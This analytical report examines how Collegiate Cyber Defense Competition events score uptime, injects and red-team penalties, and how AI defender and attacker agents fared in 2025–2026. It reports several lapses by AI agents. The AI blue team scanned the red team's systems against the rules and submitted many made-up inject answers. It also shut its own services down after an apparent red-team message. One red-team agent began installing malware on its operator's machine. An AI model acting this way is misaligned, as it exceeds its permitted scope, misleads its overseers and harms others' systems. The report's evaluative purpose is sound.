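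A good report gives the attacker's address, the time of the login and the account used. It identifies the default password as the cause and lists both thefts. The students have removed an account that the attacker added, changed the password on every machine that shared it and limited administrator logins to two workstations. They explain to the managers that customers' card details are exposed and that the company needs to tell those customers.

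A vague report reads: "A hacker got into our web server this morning. We removed the malware and changed the password." This may be true, and the repair may have worked, but the students haven't given a time or an address, and they don't seem to know about the stolen database.

An incorrect incident report blames an address that has connected to the shop every few minutes since the competition began. The address belongs to the scoring engine, so when the students block it, the shop starts failing its checks. Meanwhile, the real attacker can still log in with the default password.

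If the Northeast used these penalty values, the good report could recover all 350 points and the vague one would recover none. The wrong report would also recover none and might add to the penalty, and the shop was now losing points for failed checks as well. Mid-Atlantic officials would score the good report high and the vague one low, and might give the wrong one a negative score.

Iowa State's penalties differ. If the attacker had captured one flag and planted another, the team would lose 200 points and could recover up to 100 with good explanations. The vague report might earn a few points, since the red team can award any number from 0 to 50 for each flag.

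A report that correctly explains the login and the stolen passwords but misses the database is harder to score. Under a strict reading of rule 9.4, it is incomplete and earns nothing. If officials treat the database theft as a separate event, the team might recover 150 of the 350 points. NCCDC doesn't define "event", so the result could depend on whether the attacker submitted one finding or three.

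### How the attackers affect the total

The penalty counts only the intrusions that attackers report. Suppose two teams each suffer 20 intrusions, each worth a 100-point penalty. One team's attackers report 18 intrusions and the other's report 9. If officials accept every report, the first team loses 1,800 points and the second loses 900, although their defences were equally bad.

Differences this large are realistic. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, qweary (2026), an attacker at the 2026 Western regional, reports submitting more than 30 findings on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event previously. The attacker was using a group of AI agents that also kept a record of each access. Some of the increase must have come from breaking into more machines, but better records also make it easier to submit findings.

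The official in charge then told the red team to submit only new, creative or particularly damaging findings after the first day. This was understandable, as somebody had to review them all, but it meant that an ordinary break-in that lost a team points on Friday might not count on Saturday. If a team's penalties dropped on the second day, its defence may have improved, or its attackers may just have stopped reporting.

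Red-team leaders also decide which teams to attack harder. At the Western regional, qweary increased or reduced the pressure on particular teams when the leader asked. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* describes charts in the national red team's software that showed which blue teams were doing well and which "could use some extra attention". If leaders send more attackers after the strongest teams, the penalties will make the teams look more alike than they are. Sending more after the weakest would exaggerate the differences.

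Some red-team decisions are more personal. At the Western regional, attackers locked one team's machines with ransomware, and the team negotiated their release by agreeing to pay in squats. At the national final, a blue team's firewalls frustrated its attackers so much that their leader took down the team's name-lookup service. The students needed about an hour to recover and lost uptime as a result.

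Attack timing also affects incident reports. Before the 2015 final, the Cobalt Strike writer told students to expect the attackers to steal data silently on the first day and turn destructive on the second. Under that plan, students have few visible attacks to report on the first day.

### Roaming and assigned attackers

The two main events of 2026 that an attacker has described organised their red teams differently. At the Western regional, about 30 attackers took part over the two days and could attack any of the nine blue teams. At the national final, roughly 30 attackers faced 11 teams, including one made up of AI agents. The organisers assigned two to four attackers, including a leader, to each team. qweary writes that attackers very rarely attacked another group's team, because doing so could interfere with that group's access.

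The average number of attackers per team was similar at the Western regional (about 3.3) and the final (about 2.7). Other events have far fewer. A Western invitational earlier in the season had 45 blue teams and only 8 to 12 attackers, so each attacker had to cover roughly four to six teams. A low penalty there would be much weaker evidence of a good defence than the same penalty at the regional.

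When attackers can move between teams, every team can face the most skilled ones. At the Western regional, one attacker broke into every blue team's router, and another wrote a script that set off the lights and sirens on every team's industrial control panel that was still connected. But attackers who move between teams can choose their targets, and an attacker who wants more findings has a reason to stay with the teams that are easiest to break into.

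Assigning attackers to specific teams guarantees every team some attention, but a team may get unusually good or bad attackers. Cobalt Strike's developer nevertheless considered the 2013 final the fairest he had seen, because he had put the same backdoors on every team's Windows machines in the first minutes and checked that they worked. By 2015, the organisers also chose group leaders who had proved themselves at an earlier final, and attackers who lost access could ask colleagues to restore it. When one group stole valuable data, the others went after the same data on the networks of the teams they were assigned.

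These measures make the start fairly equal if the opening scripts work, but they don't equalise what follows. In 2013, each pair of attackers decided what to do once inside, and two of the ten blue teams had no opponent using Cobalt Strike's software for that stage. The writer was describing his own red team and product, so his view of the red team's fairness calls for some caution.

Red-team groups can also be uneven in size. In 2026, qweary's group had four members, about one and a half times the average, and attacked one of the strongest blue teams. The group's accepted findings totaled more than 2,500 points, while the blue team earned fewer than 1,000 points for its services and finished sixth of ten. The result doesn't show how the blue team would have done against two attackers, or against a group that submitted fewer findings.

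One attack at that final does allow a fairer comparison, because the red team planted the same malware on every team's network. This team was the first to find and remove it. When the attackers activated it, almost every service on the scoreboard failed except this team's, although qweary was already keeping six or seven of the team's services down by other means.

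## How the parts add up to one score

CCDC organisers combine service points, inject marks and red-team penalties into a single total, and the team with the highest total wins. The weights differ between events.

NCCDC sets no percentages in its national rules, which list only what earns and loses points. In its answers to common questions, NCCDC tells students that services and injects are each worth roughly half of the available points, with deductions for intrusions and broken service level agreements. NCCDC describes the At-Large regional in the same words. Four contests have more exact figures:

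| Event | Working services | Tasks and documents | Intrusions and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast regional, 2026 | 50% | 50% | Up to 50% deducted |
| Mid-Atlantic qualifier, 2025 | 35–50% | 35–50% | 10–20% |
| Iowa State | 40% (scans 20, usability 20) | 25% (anomalies 15, documentation 10) | 35% (flags 20, red-team evaluation 10, intrusion reports 5) |
| CyberForce, 2025 | 35% (uptime 20, website 15) | 40% (video briefing 12.5, security documentation 12.5, puzzles 15) | 25% |

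These columns fit the two CCDC regions well but the other two contests only roughly. According to CyberForce Competition's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025), for example, the uptime share also covers the output of a simulated oil rig. Teams hand in the video and the security documentation before the day of the attacks, so a quarter of the CyberForce score doesn't depend on how they respond that day.

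The Northeast also differs from the others in that it scores security only through deductions. A team that keeps every attacker out loses no points but earns none, whereas a Mid-Atlantic team earns points in the security part of the score.

qweary gives placings for the 2026 Western regional but no weights. qweary's account of the national final has none either, so nobody can tell from it whether lost service points or accepted findings did more to hold back the sixth-placed team.

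### How weights can decide the winner

Suppose Team A has 95% uptime and scores 60% on injects, while Team B has 70% uptime and scores 85% on injects. Both teams do equally well against the red team, so the table omits the red team score.

| Weights (services/injects/security) | Team A | Team B | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 50/35/15 | 68.5 | 64.75 | A wins by 3.75 |
| 45/40/15 | 66.75 | 65.5 | A wins by 1.25 |
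| 35/50/15 | 63.25 | 67 | B wins by 3.75 |
| 50/50, with deductions (Northeast) | 77.5 | 77.5 | Tie |

Team A leads by 25 percentage points on uptime and trails by 25 on injects, so its overall lead is 25 times the uptime weight minus the inject weight. The first three splits all lie within the Mid-Atlantic range, so either team could win with the same performances under the published rules.

The National CyberWatch Center lets the judges decide exactly how to split the score between the parts, and its packet sets no deadline for that decision. Judges who set the split after seeing the marks could determine the winner of a close contest, even unintentionally. There is no sign that this has happened, but organisers could prevent it by publishing the split before the event.

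Weights can change the ranking when the leading teams have different strengths, as they might if one college recruits mainly system administrators and another has several good writers. If one team scores higher than another on every part, it finishes ahead whatever the weights are.

The published weights also don't show how much each part separates the teams. Services and injects have equal weight in Northeast events, but suppose uptime ranges from 85% to 95% and inject marks range from 20% to 60%. The best team on services would lead the worst by only five points, while the best on injects would lead by 20, so injects would mostly decide the ranking. Ranked grading alone can have this effect, because it spreads out the marks even when the answers are similar.

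### When switching a service off pays

With a single total, students can weigh a hard decision in points. Suppose a Northeast team runs ten equally valuable services. Services make up 50 of the 100 available points, so each is worth five over the whole event. Halfway through, the students see an attacker closing in on a working service and consider switching it off for the rest of the event. Doing so would give up the 2.5 points it could still earn.

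If only these points mattered, they should switch it off when

p × L > R

where p is the chance that the attacker will break in if the service stays on, L is the penalty for that break-in, and R is what the service can still earn. With R at 2.5, shutting down pays whenever the expected penalty is more than 2.5 points. If the break-in would lose the team ten points, the chance of it has to be above 25%.

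Other consequences move that threshold a long way:

| What else the students expect | Chance of a break-in above which shutting down pays |
|---|---:|
| Nothing else | 25% |
| A one-point service-level penalty for switching off | 35% |
| That penalty, and the loss of 1.2 points on an inject that needs the service | 47% |
| An incident report that would recover half the break-in penalty | 50% |
| An attacker who would immediately take the service down anyway | 20% |

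Each of the last two rows changes only what it describes. If the students were certain a good incident report would recover the whole penalty, as it can in the Northeast, shutting down would never be worthwhile.

Northeast students must guess most of these numbers because NECCDL sets no fixed penalty for disconnecting a service. Iowa State's organisers judge overreaction separately. ISEAGE has the red team award up to 100 of its 250 evaluation points, or 4% of the total score, for rational responses to attacks. It gives blocking large ranges of addresses and removing users' web content as examples of bad responses, and accepts that doing nothing may be the right one.

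The decision to switch a service off also depends on how much time is left. With an eighth of the event left, the service in the example can earn only 0.625 points, so a 7% chance of a ten-point penalty is enough to justify switching it off. If the danger comes from an attacker who might find a way in at any time, p falls roughly in step with the points left to earn, so the decision stays about the same. But an attacker who already controls a neighbouring machine may need only a few minutes. Students facing that attacker have a good reason to switch the service off near the end of the competition, while a real company would have less reason to, because it would still have customers the next morning.

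Some teams at the Western regional unplugged the industrial control panel that represented a hydroelectric plant. According to qweary, they accepted the lost points and avoided the attack that hit every panel still connected. Whether they came out ahead depends on how many points the panel was worth and how large the penalty for the attack was, and qweary gives neither figure.

CyberForce removes the choice for some machines. The attackers already controlled two machines in its 2025 network, and CyberForce did not let teams block ports or addresses there. Teams could also lose points for changes that disrupted the red team's work on them. The next year's scenario makes the dilemma explicit, warning teams that some responses are fast but risky while others "are safe but cost time and output" (CyberForce Competition, 2026).

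Students can often avoid the choice. Changing a stolen password or limiting administrator logins to one workstation reduces the chance of a break-in while the service keeps earning points. The calculation is most useful when they have already taken these steps and the attacker keeps coming back.

### What the Northeast cap does

NECCDL caps the red-team deduction at half of the possible points, so a team scored out of 100 can lose at most 50 points to the red team, however many break-ins the officials accept.

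Suppose a team has 90% uptime and an inject mark of 38%, the average at the 2026 regional. It earns 45 points for uptime and 19 for injects, a total of 64. If the attackers' accepted findings add up to 80 penalty points, only 50 are deducted, so the team finishes with 14 points instead of −16. With only 10 penalty points, it would finish with 54.

The cap therefore keeps a badly breached team in the contest without putting it close to the leaders. This still helps, because students who think they have no chance tend to stop trying. Magill writes that his university's team has gone from last place to first within hours, and that teams miss out on good results by losing hope.

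But the cap limits only the penalty. It doesn't restore the points a team fails to earn while attackers keep its services down. On the second day of the 2026 national final, Magill's team was competing for first place in uptime when the red team cut off its access to everything. He considered the contest more or less over for his team, with hours left.

Once a team reaches the penalty cap, further intrusions add no penalty. L in the shutdown calculation falls to zero, so the team would score best by leaving every threatened service on. An attacker could then steal the customer database without affecting the team's score, unless the theft also disrupted a service. Students can't see their penalties during the event, so they would have to guess that they had reached the cap. This weakens the bad incentive, but a team that knows attackers are throughout its network could guess correctly.

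The cap also complicates the scoring of incident reports. Suppose the team with 80 points of accepted findings recovers 20 through its reports. If officials subtract those 20 points before applying the cap, 60 points of findings remain, so the deduction stays at 50 and the team gains nothing. If they apply the cap first, the deduction falls to 30 and the team's total rises from 14 to 34. The Northeast rules don't specify the order. Applying the cap first would give badly breached teams a reason to keep investigating, but a team with 80 points of findings could then end up with the same deduction as one with 50.

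Other contests limit how many points a team can lose to attackers by giving security a fixed share of the score, and the size of that share can change who wins. Suppose Team C has 90% uptime and scores 70% on injects, but the attackers break into everything. Team D has 60% uptime and scores 40% on injects, and nobody breaks in. Under the Northeast rules, C gets 80 − 50 = 30 points and D gets 50. Under the Mid-Atlantic rules, if C earns nothing for security and D earns full marks, C wins by between 4 and 17 points, depending on the split the judges choose.

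The Northeast result seems closer to what a company would want, since a working website does little to make up for losing all of a firm's data. But a large deduction makes the total depend more on how many attackers a team faced and how carefully those attackers recorded their findings. The Mid-Atlantic weights give a steadier ranking, but they give teams less incentive to keep attackers out.

### For and against a single total

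The main argument for a single total is that it makes defenders weigh security against keeping the business running. If organisers named a separate winner for each of the three scores, a team could aim for the security prize by switching off its services. A single total also helps a region choose the one team it has to send to the national final.

Students can weigh one part of the competition against another only if they know what each is worth. CyberForce makes this fairly easy because it publishes the value of every part out of 10,000 points. For example, a team loses 150 points for restoring a machine's original image. If the 12 required services shared all 2,000 uptime points equally, each would be worth about 167, and the four that run on the mail machine would be worth about 667 over the full day. If all four fail and only a fresh image will bring them back, restoring the machine gains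 more points than it loses as long as at least a quarter of the day remains.

A Northeast team can't make the same calculation with confidence, because NECCDL publishes the deduction for rebuilding a server but not the number of points a service earns. Good decisions still improve the score, but students have to rely on judgment to make them.

The strongest argument against a single total is that teams can reach the same total with opposite performances. Teams A and B in the earlier example tie on 77.5 in the Northeast if neither suffers an intrusion. A third team with 95% uptime, 95% on injects and 17.5 points of penalties would also have 77.5. One of these teams needs to work on its injects, another on keeping services running and the third on keeping attackers out, but none of them could learn this from the total. Similarly, the AI blue team's placing at the Western regional, fifth of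 nine, doesn't show that it fell behind most student teams on uptime and submitted far more injects than they did.

Adding the parts also lets a team make up for any failure with success elsewhere. Iowa State limits this by requiring a minimum uptime to place. Organisers could also multiply the parts instead of adding them, which favours balanced teams. With equal weights, Teams A and B tie when their marks are added, but the square root of the product is 75.5% for A and 77.1% for B, so B would win. A team with no uptime would score zero however well it did on injects. But multiplying would make it harder for students to work out what an hour of downtime had done to their score.

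Totals from different events can't be compared. A team with 90% uptime, 70% on injects and no intrusions would score 80 points in the Northeast. In the Mid-Atlantic, where uptime counts for 45%, injects for 40% and security for 15%, the same team would score 83.5 if it got full marks for security. Even if the weights were the same, the networks, graders and attackers would still differ. The weights can also change within one contest. Automated scans count for 20% in one edition of Iowa State's guide and 15% in another edition from ISEAGE.

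Organisers could keep using the single total to choose a winner and publish the score for each part beside it. They already have these scores, and NCCDC allows officials to share scores after a competition. The national final's second-day rankings already name the leading teams in each category, but without their scores, so a team can't tell whether it missed the list by one point or several hundred.

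## AI defenders and AI-assisted attackers in the 2025 and 2026 events

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, entered AI blue teams in CCDC events in 2025 and 2026. In the four known results, Claude never won but always finished ahead of some student teams.

| Event | Claude's place | Student teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
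| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The 2025 placings come from Anthropic's own account, which covers only that year. The 2026 regional placing comes from qweary, who attacked the blue teams there. The placing qweary reports for the national final matches the one in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

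These may not be all of Claude's results. qweary writes that Anthropic also had two AI blue teams at a qualifier before the 2026 regional, but doesn't say where they finished.

The placings are also unofficial, at least under the national rules. NCCDC admits only full-time students as competitors, so an AI team can play only as an unranked exhibition team. Dakota State University, which won the 2026 final, says ten teams took part and doesn't mention an eleventh. The 2026 rules don't mention AI.

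### Claude's first season

The February 2025 qualifier lasted eight hours. Anthropic calls it a preliminary experiment and says that the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students. Anthropic's researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. Tenth place is weak evidence of how well Claude could defend a network, because the lighter attacks helped it and the outdated tool hurt it, both by unknown amounts.

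The regional in March was a harder test, with 16 hours of play over two days against teams that had qualified. Claude had a better tool by then, with an interface closer to what a person would see. Anthropic also divided the work among agents with different roles, such as securing machines and responding to incidents. Anthropic says Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the students' services.

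Anthropic gives no uptime figures to support this. If it is right, Claude must have lost points elsewhere to finish only sixth, probably on injects or intrusions.

The model may also have changed between the two events. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced model during that spring's contests, but Anthropic released it on 24 February, about two weeks after the qualifier.

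Claude failed in some ways that a student would not. One server at the regional played an aquarium animation to anyone who logged in. A person can stop it with one key combination, but the text drawings of fish filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Claude's setup then automatically summarised the text and passed the summary to a fresh copy of the model, but the goal of logging in was lost. Claude never got into that server, so it couldn't have changed the passwords there or repaired anything the attackers broke.

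At the qualifier, Claude dealt with its limited memory by writing itself summaries of its progress. This worked for a while, but Claude eventually began writing philosophical reflections instead of working. Anthropic says it still doesn't entirely understand why.

Both failures are partly problems of endurance. Claude showed the same weakness in another contest that Anthropic entered in 2025, when it solved 13 of 30 hacking challenges in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. A fast start helps less in CCDC, where teams must defend their services all day to keep earning points.

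### The 2026 Western regional, element by element

Nearly everything known about how the AI team scored in March 2026 comes from qweary, who attacked the AI team, built an AI tool for the red team and had asked Anthropic to pay for the red team's AI use. qweary openly describes what went wrong on both sides but gives no uptime percentages or inject marks. Some of the account, such as the judging of injects, is second-hand.

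Two research fellows from Anthropic ran the team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The team had the same scored services and injects as the students, apart from a few physical devices. The network was the largest of the season, with nearly twice as many scored services as earlier invitational events had.

The AI team did worse than most of the eight student teams both at keeping services running and at avoiding red-team penalties. If "most" means at least five, it ranked sixth or lower on each. It finished fifth overall, so its inject scores must have raised its overall rank.

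qweary believes the AI team submitted more inject responses than all the other blue teams combined. The orange team judged over half of the AI team's responses nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

The first of these claims is hard to take literally. Every team received the same injects. If there were 20, and the eight student teams answered 88% of them, as teams did at that month's Northeast regional, the students would have submitted about 141 answers. The AI team would have needed more than seven answers per inject to exceed that total. Either the Western students answered far fewer injects, the AI team submitted several answers to the same inject, or qweary's estimate is too high.

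The AI team could have scored well on injects even with so many rejections. If it answered every inject once and got full marks for 45% of them, it would average 45%, compared with 38% for the Northeast students. The two regions may grade differently, so this shows only that a team can outscore others even when most of its answers are rejected. The score also doesn't account for the work a manager would have to do to identify the wrong reports, which would be 11 out of every 20 at that rate.

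On the second day, an attacker took down the AI team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring their services but then switched them off again, apparently to remove intrusions they wrongly thought they had found. qweary thinks a message from the red team had influenced them. The agents eventually corrected the mistake, but many services were slow to recover.

If the event had 16 hours of play, as in 2025, a team would lose 6.25% of its available service points for each hour that all its services were down. qweary doesn't say how long the outage lasted, so we don't know how much it contributed to the AI team's poor uptime. But the pattern resembles the Hack The Box matches described earlier, where AI defenders also lost availability points by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability.

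The AI team boasted in a letter it printed for the red team that it had filed seven incident reports with screenshots. According to qweary, the letter also gave the wrong address for the server that controlled the attack. Any report based on that address would have been wrong. There is no record of how the officials graded the seven reports.

The AI team broke the rules by scanning and probing the red team's own systems. After qweary objected, the organisers talked to the AI team about the rules, according to the account. The national penalty for this is immediate disqualification, but the AI team kept its fifth place.

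The letter may have broken another rule, since NCCDC doesn't let blue teams initiate contact with the red team during play. It began as a response to an inject that asked every team to print a message, and the organisers reportedly loved it. Students at the same event were bribing the attackers with cookies, so nobody seems to have enforced the rule strictly. The scanning is more serious, because an agent that targets other people's systems in a competition might also do so while defending a real company.

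### The 2026 national final

Four weeks later, Anthropic's team faced ten student teams at the national final. The Star reports that the team had up to 32 agents and worked with little help from Anthropic's employees. It finished seventh, one place below UT San Antonio.

All but one of the student teams had won their regions, so at least three of the four teams that finished below the AI were regional champions. This makes seventh place look somewhat better than fifth at a regional.

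Each blue team at the final had its own small group of attackers. The AI team's attackers were David Cowen, the former red-team captain, and Evan Anderson, who runs a security company. A different pair might have done more or less damage.

Neither qweary nor The Star breaks down the AI team's score by element, so it is unclear whether the team has fixed its uptime problems since March or relied on injects again.

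### AI on the attackers' side

Red-team members at the final also used AI and kept control of it. The Star describes seven of them working from a hotel suite in Las Vegas. Dan Borges, a security engineer, gave his agents a repetitive job across several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. Cowen and Anderson relied so heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software, that they sometimes went out for food while it kept working. Once, while they were out for lunch, an agent got into a machine that a blue team had just changed.

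The agents also made mistakes. One of Borges's agents started to install malware on his own computer to see what it did. Cowen said the agents are only as good as the people using them, and he and Anderson gave them narrow tasks and watched for serious errors. The article therefore describes what experts can do with AI agents, but it gives no figures for what the same experts would have achieved without them.

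The Western regional came closer to such a comparison. Its red team included eight advanced students. Four of them used Swarnam, a group of cooperating AI agents that qweary had built, and the other four didn't. qweary calls the difference in output between people who used the tool and those who didn't "immense".

That is an impression from the tool's developer, who doesn't report how many findings either group of students submitted. There are other problems too:

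- qweary doesn't say how the students were divided. If the keener or more experienced ones chose the tool, they might have done better anyway.
- The students with the tool got extra help, because qweary spent much of the first day setting up their machines and teaching them.
- Technical problems disrupted the tool on the first day, and some of the students fell back on simpler methods or their own accounts.
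- qweary passed on access to teammates throughout the event, so students without the tool may have benefited from it as well.

The first two would exaggerate the tool's effect, and the last two would hide some of it. qweary also suspects that the students who worked by hand learned more, which matters in an event meant for education.

qweary's own count rose from between 5 and 10 findings per event to more than 30 in one day.

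But other things had changed besides the tool. The network had nearly twice as many scored services as at the invitationals. If findings rise in proportion to services, an attacker who used to submit 5 to 10 findings would now submit 10 to 20, and the remaining increase would be only 1.5 to 3 times. qweary was also in a first year of red-team work, had practiced at several more events by March, and was now sitting beside some of the best attackers in the field. On the other hand, one of the earlier invitationals had 45 blue teams instead of nine, so it may have had more easy targets.

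AI probably did make a large difference. Nobody can say how large from one person's totals at different events.

Contests with far more data have the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* covers a Hack The Box event in which registered AI agents held 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. A third of the top 100 teams had a registered AI agent, but the best teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. The typical challenge was also solved about 12 hours earlier than two years before, but the challenges, the players and their preparation had all changed, and the data can't separate these causes.

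How much AI helps also depends heavily on when it was measured. RAND, an American research institute, once gave people AI tools for hacking tasks and found no statistically significant improvement. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The AI solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. A team that found chatbots useless in 2025 would have been wrong to assume that agents would also be useless in spring 2026.

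### AI help for the students

Anthropic gave each student team at the 2026 Western regional $100 of credit for Claude. qweary describes the AI team's own use as unlimited.

The $100 credit comes to $12.50 per student for a full team of eight over two days. That would pay for plenty of questions and short scripts, but not for dozens of agents running all day. Neither Anthropic nor the organisers have published how much of the credit the teams used or what they used it for, although Anthropic logged the sponsored accounts of both blue and red teams.

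The sponsored credit is hard to reconcile with the national rules, which limit teams to free internet resources and don't let the tools they write depend on outside cloud services. A student's own paid AI subscription would therefore break the rules. Sponsored credit at least gives every team the same amount, and regions can set local rules.

Using AI also meant that the students had to protect their chatbot conversations. One attacker at the regional obtained every conversation the student teams had with Claude, including their questions about billing. A team that pastes its passwords, network plans or draft incident reports into a chatbot creates another copy that attackers can find.

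qweary concludes from the regional that the students' better uptime says something important about human judgement. That may be true, but the students had Claude too. The event compared people who had a limited amount of AI help with a team of AI agents that had hardly any human help. It didn't include a student team without AI, so it can't show how much of the students' lead came from their own judgement.

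Blue teams at the national final had a weaker kind of help, the chat-only AI that Magill describes.

### What blurs the placings

Many conditions differed between the AI team and the students, and they push in different directions:

| Difference | Where | Likely effect on the AI team's place |
|---|---|---|
| The red team attacked it less aggressively | 2025 qualifier | Better |
| It had an outdated tool | 2025 qualifier | Worse |
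| It had no cameras or other physical devices to defend | Both Western regionals | Probably better |
| It had 30 or more agents, against up to eight students per team | Both 2026 events | Better |
| Student teams had AI help | Both 2026 events | Worse |
| It broke a rule without being disqualified | 2026 regional | Better |
| It had its own pair of attackers | National final | Unknown |

Anthropic says Claude had an advantage in 2025 because the students had to defend vulnerable security cameras and Claude didn't. In 2026, the AI team also lacked a thermal printer and the control panel for the simulated hydroelectric plant, so it never had to choose, as the students did, between unplugging the panel and leaving it open to attack. But qweary doesn't say whether the AI team received points for the panel, lost them or had the panel left out of its score, so the effect on its score is unclear.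 The missing devices probably mattered less at the national final, where the students competed online.

The number of agents is also hard to interpret. Thirty-two agents outnumber eight students four to one, and CCDC limits teams to eight so that a college can't win by sending more people. Agents can work on many machines at once and don't need breaks. But they can also duplicate or undo each other's work, and a person who knows the whole network may be as useful as several agents that each know one server. Cutting the AI team to eight agents wouldn't make the contest equal either, because one agent isn't equivalent to one student.

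Changes on all sides also make it hard to measure progress from year to year. Claude rose only one place at the Western regional between 2025 and 2026, despite a year of rapid improvement in AI. Its defence may still have improved a lot, because placings are relative and the students also had AI help in 2026. The network was also larger that year, and some attackers had AI agents.

Anthropic thought that Claude's services held up better than the students' in 2025, while qweary thought they did worse in 2026. These judgements may contradict each other less than they seem to, because the second AI team faced a harder event. They also come from opposite sides, since Anthropic built the defender and qweary was trying to break in.

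None of these events was a controlled comparison of human and AI defenders. Each had one AI team, except the 2026 qualifier, which had two. A good or bad day could easily move a team several places, and without point totals nobody can tell whether fifth place was close to fourth or far behind.

### How far newer models have moved on

The Star wrote in spring 2026 that AI systems could not yet match experienced security professionals, or even the country's most promising students. Since then, models have become much better at attacking networks.

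The clearest evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks to test AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without human help in every completed run.

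This network, which the institute calls Zero Energy, is much better protected than the ones CCDC students inherit. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and deliberately left no way in, so the models had to find routes the designers didn't know about.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for each model:

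| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would just fit into the 16 hours of a Western regional. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, half the AI credit each student team received. Such an AI attacker would presumably need much less time on a network as weak as CCDC's, where human attackers often get in within minutes.

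Some conditions made the test easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The absence of defenders matters most for a comparison with CCDC. A blue team that notices an intruder can change passwords, block connections and rebuild servers, so the attacker has to start again. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after its April test, the institute said its earlier networks had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

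Newer models may have improved least at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every test of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but the same model has since broken into a hardened network in the Zero Energy result. The evasion score is therefore the better reason to think that alert defenders could still make a difference.

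The 2026 events therefore provide little evidence of how a current AI attack agent would perform against a student team. The agents that Cowen and Borges directed in April needed close supervision. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a better-protected network without supervision, though it didn't face a team of eight students trying to remove it.

There is less new evidence about defence. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a system for defending live office and industrial networks that addresses at least one of the problems Claude had in 2025. It reports that raw security logs are too large and noisy for a language model to reason about directly. The system therefore first extracts the signs of an attack and groups them by the account or program responsible, so the model never has to read everything a machine produces.

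Fixed rules respond to simple threats within a set time, and a language model handles attacks whose traces are spread over several machines. In tests on live networks, the model contained attacks that the rules alone couldn't, without making the system worse at stopping simpler ones. The developers' measure also counts the damage that a defence does to its own network, so it would have counted the AI team's shutdowns at the Western regional. It is similar to CCDC's combination of uptime and penalties, but it has nothing like injects, where the AI team produced the most work and the most mistakes.

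## Which scoring elements suit trials of AI attack agents

CCDC organisers keep score to rank defenders, whereas a trial of an AI attack agent measures the attacker, with the students as part of the test conditions. NCCDC's rules score only the blue teams. A researcher who judged the agent by their totals would therefore mix its successes with the quality of the students' business reports and with outages the students caused themselves.

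Most of the design is still useful if researchers change what each element is for:

| Element | Verdict | Role in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Keep | Stops defenders from winning by disconnecting, and shows what the attacker took down |
| Recovery charges | Keep | Show the repairs the attacker made necessary |
| Injects | Keep, but leave the grade out of the attacker's result | Give every team the same workload |
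| Red-team penalties | Replace | A time-stamped log records access gained, held and lost |
| Incident reports | Alter | Researchers match them to the log to measure detection |

### Uptime and the cause of each outage

Without an uptime requirement, defenders can beat almost any attacker by disconnecting their network. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set an AI attack agent against AI defenders on simulated networks. On an undefended network of 30 machines, the agent captured 20 of 30 flags. When AI defenders controlled every machine, it captured none, but only because the defenders had set the firewalls to drop all traffic, making every server unreachable. The cheapest of these defences cost $1.31 in AI fees. It would get a perfect score if only flags counted, but it would fail CCDC's service checks.

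In another run on the same network, a single defender locked itself out of a web server while setting up the firewall. The attacker couldn't reach that server either, and the attacker's total fell from 20 flags to 18. This made the defender's mistake look like a small success. Balassone and colleagues had already found that AI defenders lost their advantage over attackers once they also had to keep services available.

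Researchers also need to know why each check failed. Suppose ten equally weighted services get 960 checks in total and fail 120 of them, so uptime is 87.5%. If the attack agent caused 48 of those failures, the students 60 and a fault in the competition network 12, the agent reduced uptime by only 5 percentage points.

Attackers and defenders can both contribute to an outage. At the 2026 national final, qweary filled a server's disk and had a script keep it full, which seems to have kept one service down for most of the second day. The disk filled so quickly because the blue team was logging every packet that crossed its network. A reasonable rule is to hold the attacker responsible for any outage that wouldn't have happened without the attack, and to note where the defenders made it worse.

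An outage needs a separate label if students switched off a working service because an intruder was getting close. If 30 of the students' 60 failures in the example came from such shutdowns, the researcher could report that the agent caused a service loss of between 5% and 8.1%. Labelling takes judgement, and people who built the agent may be biased. Two people could label the outages independently, without knowing which attacker each team faced.

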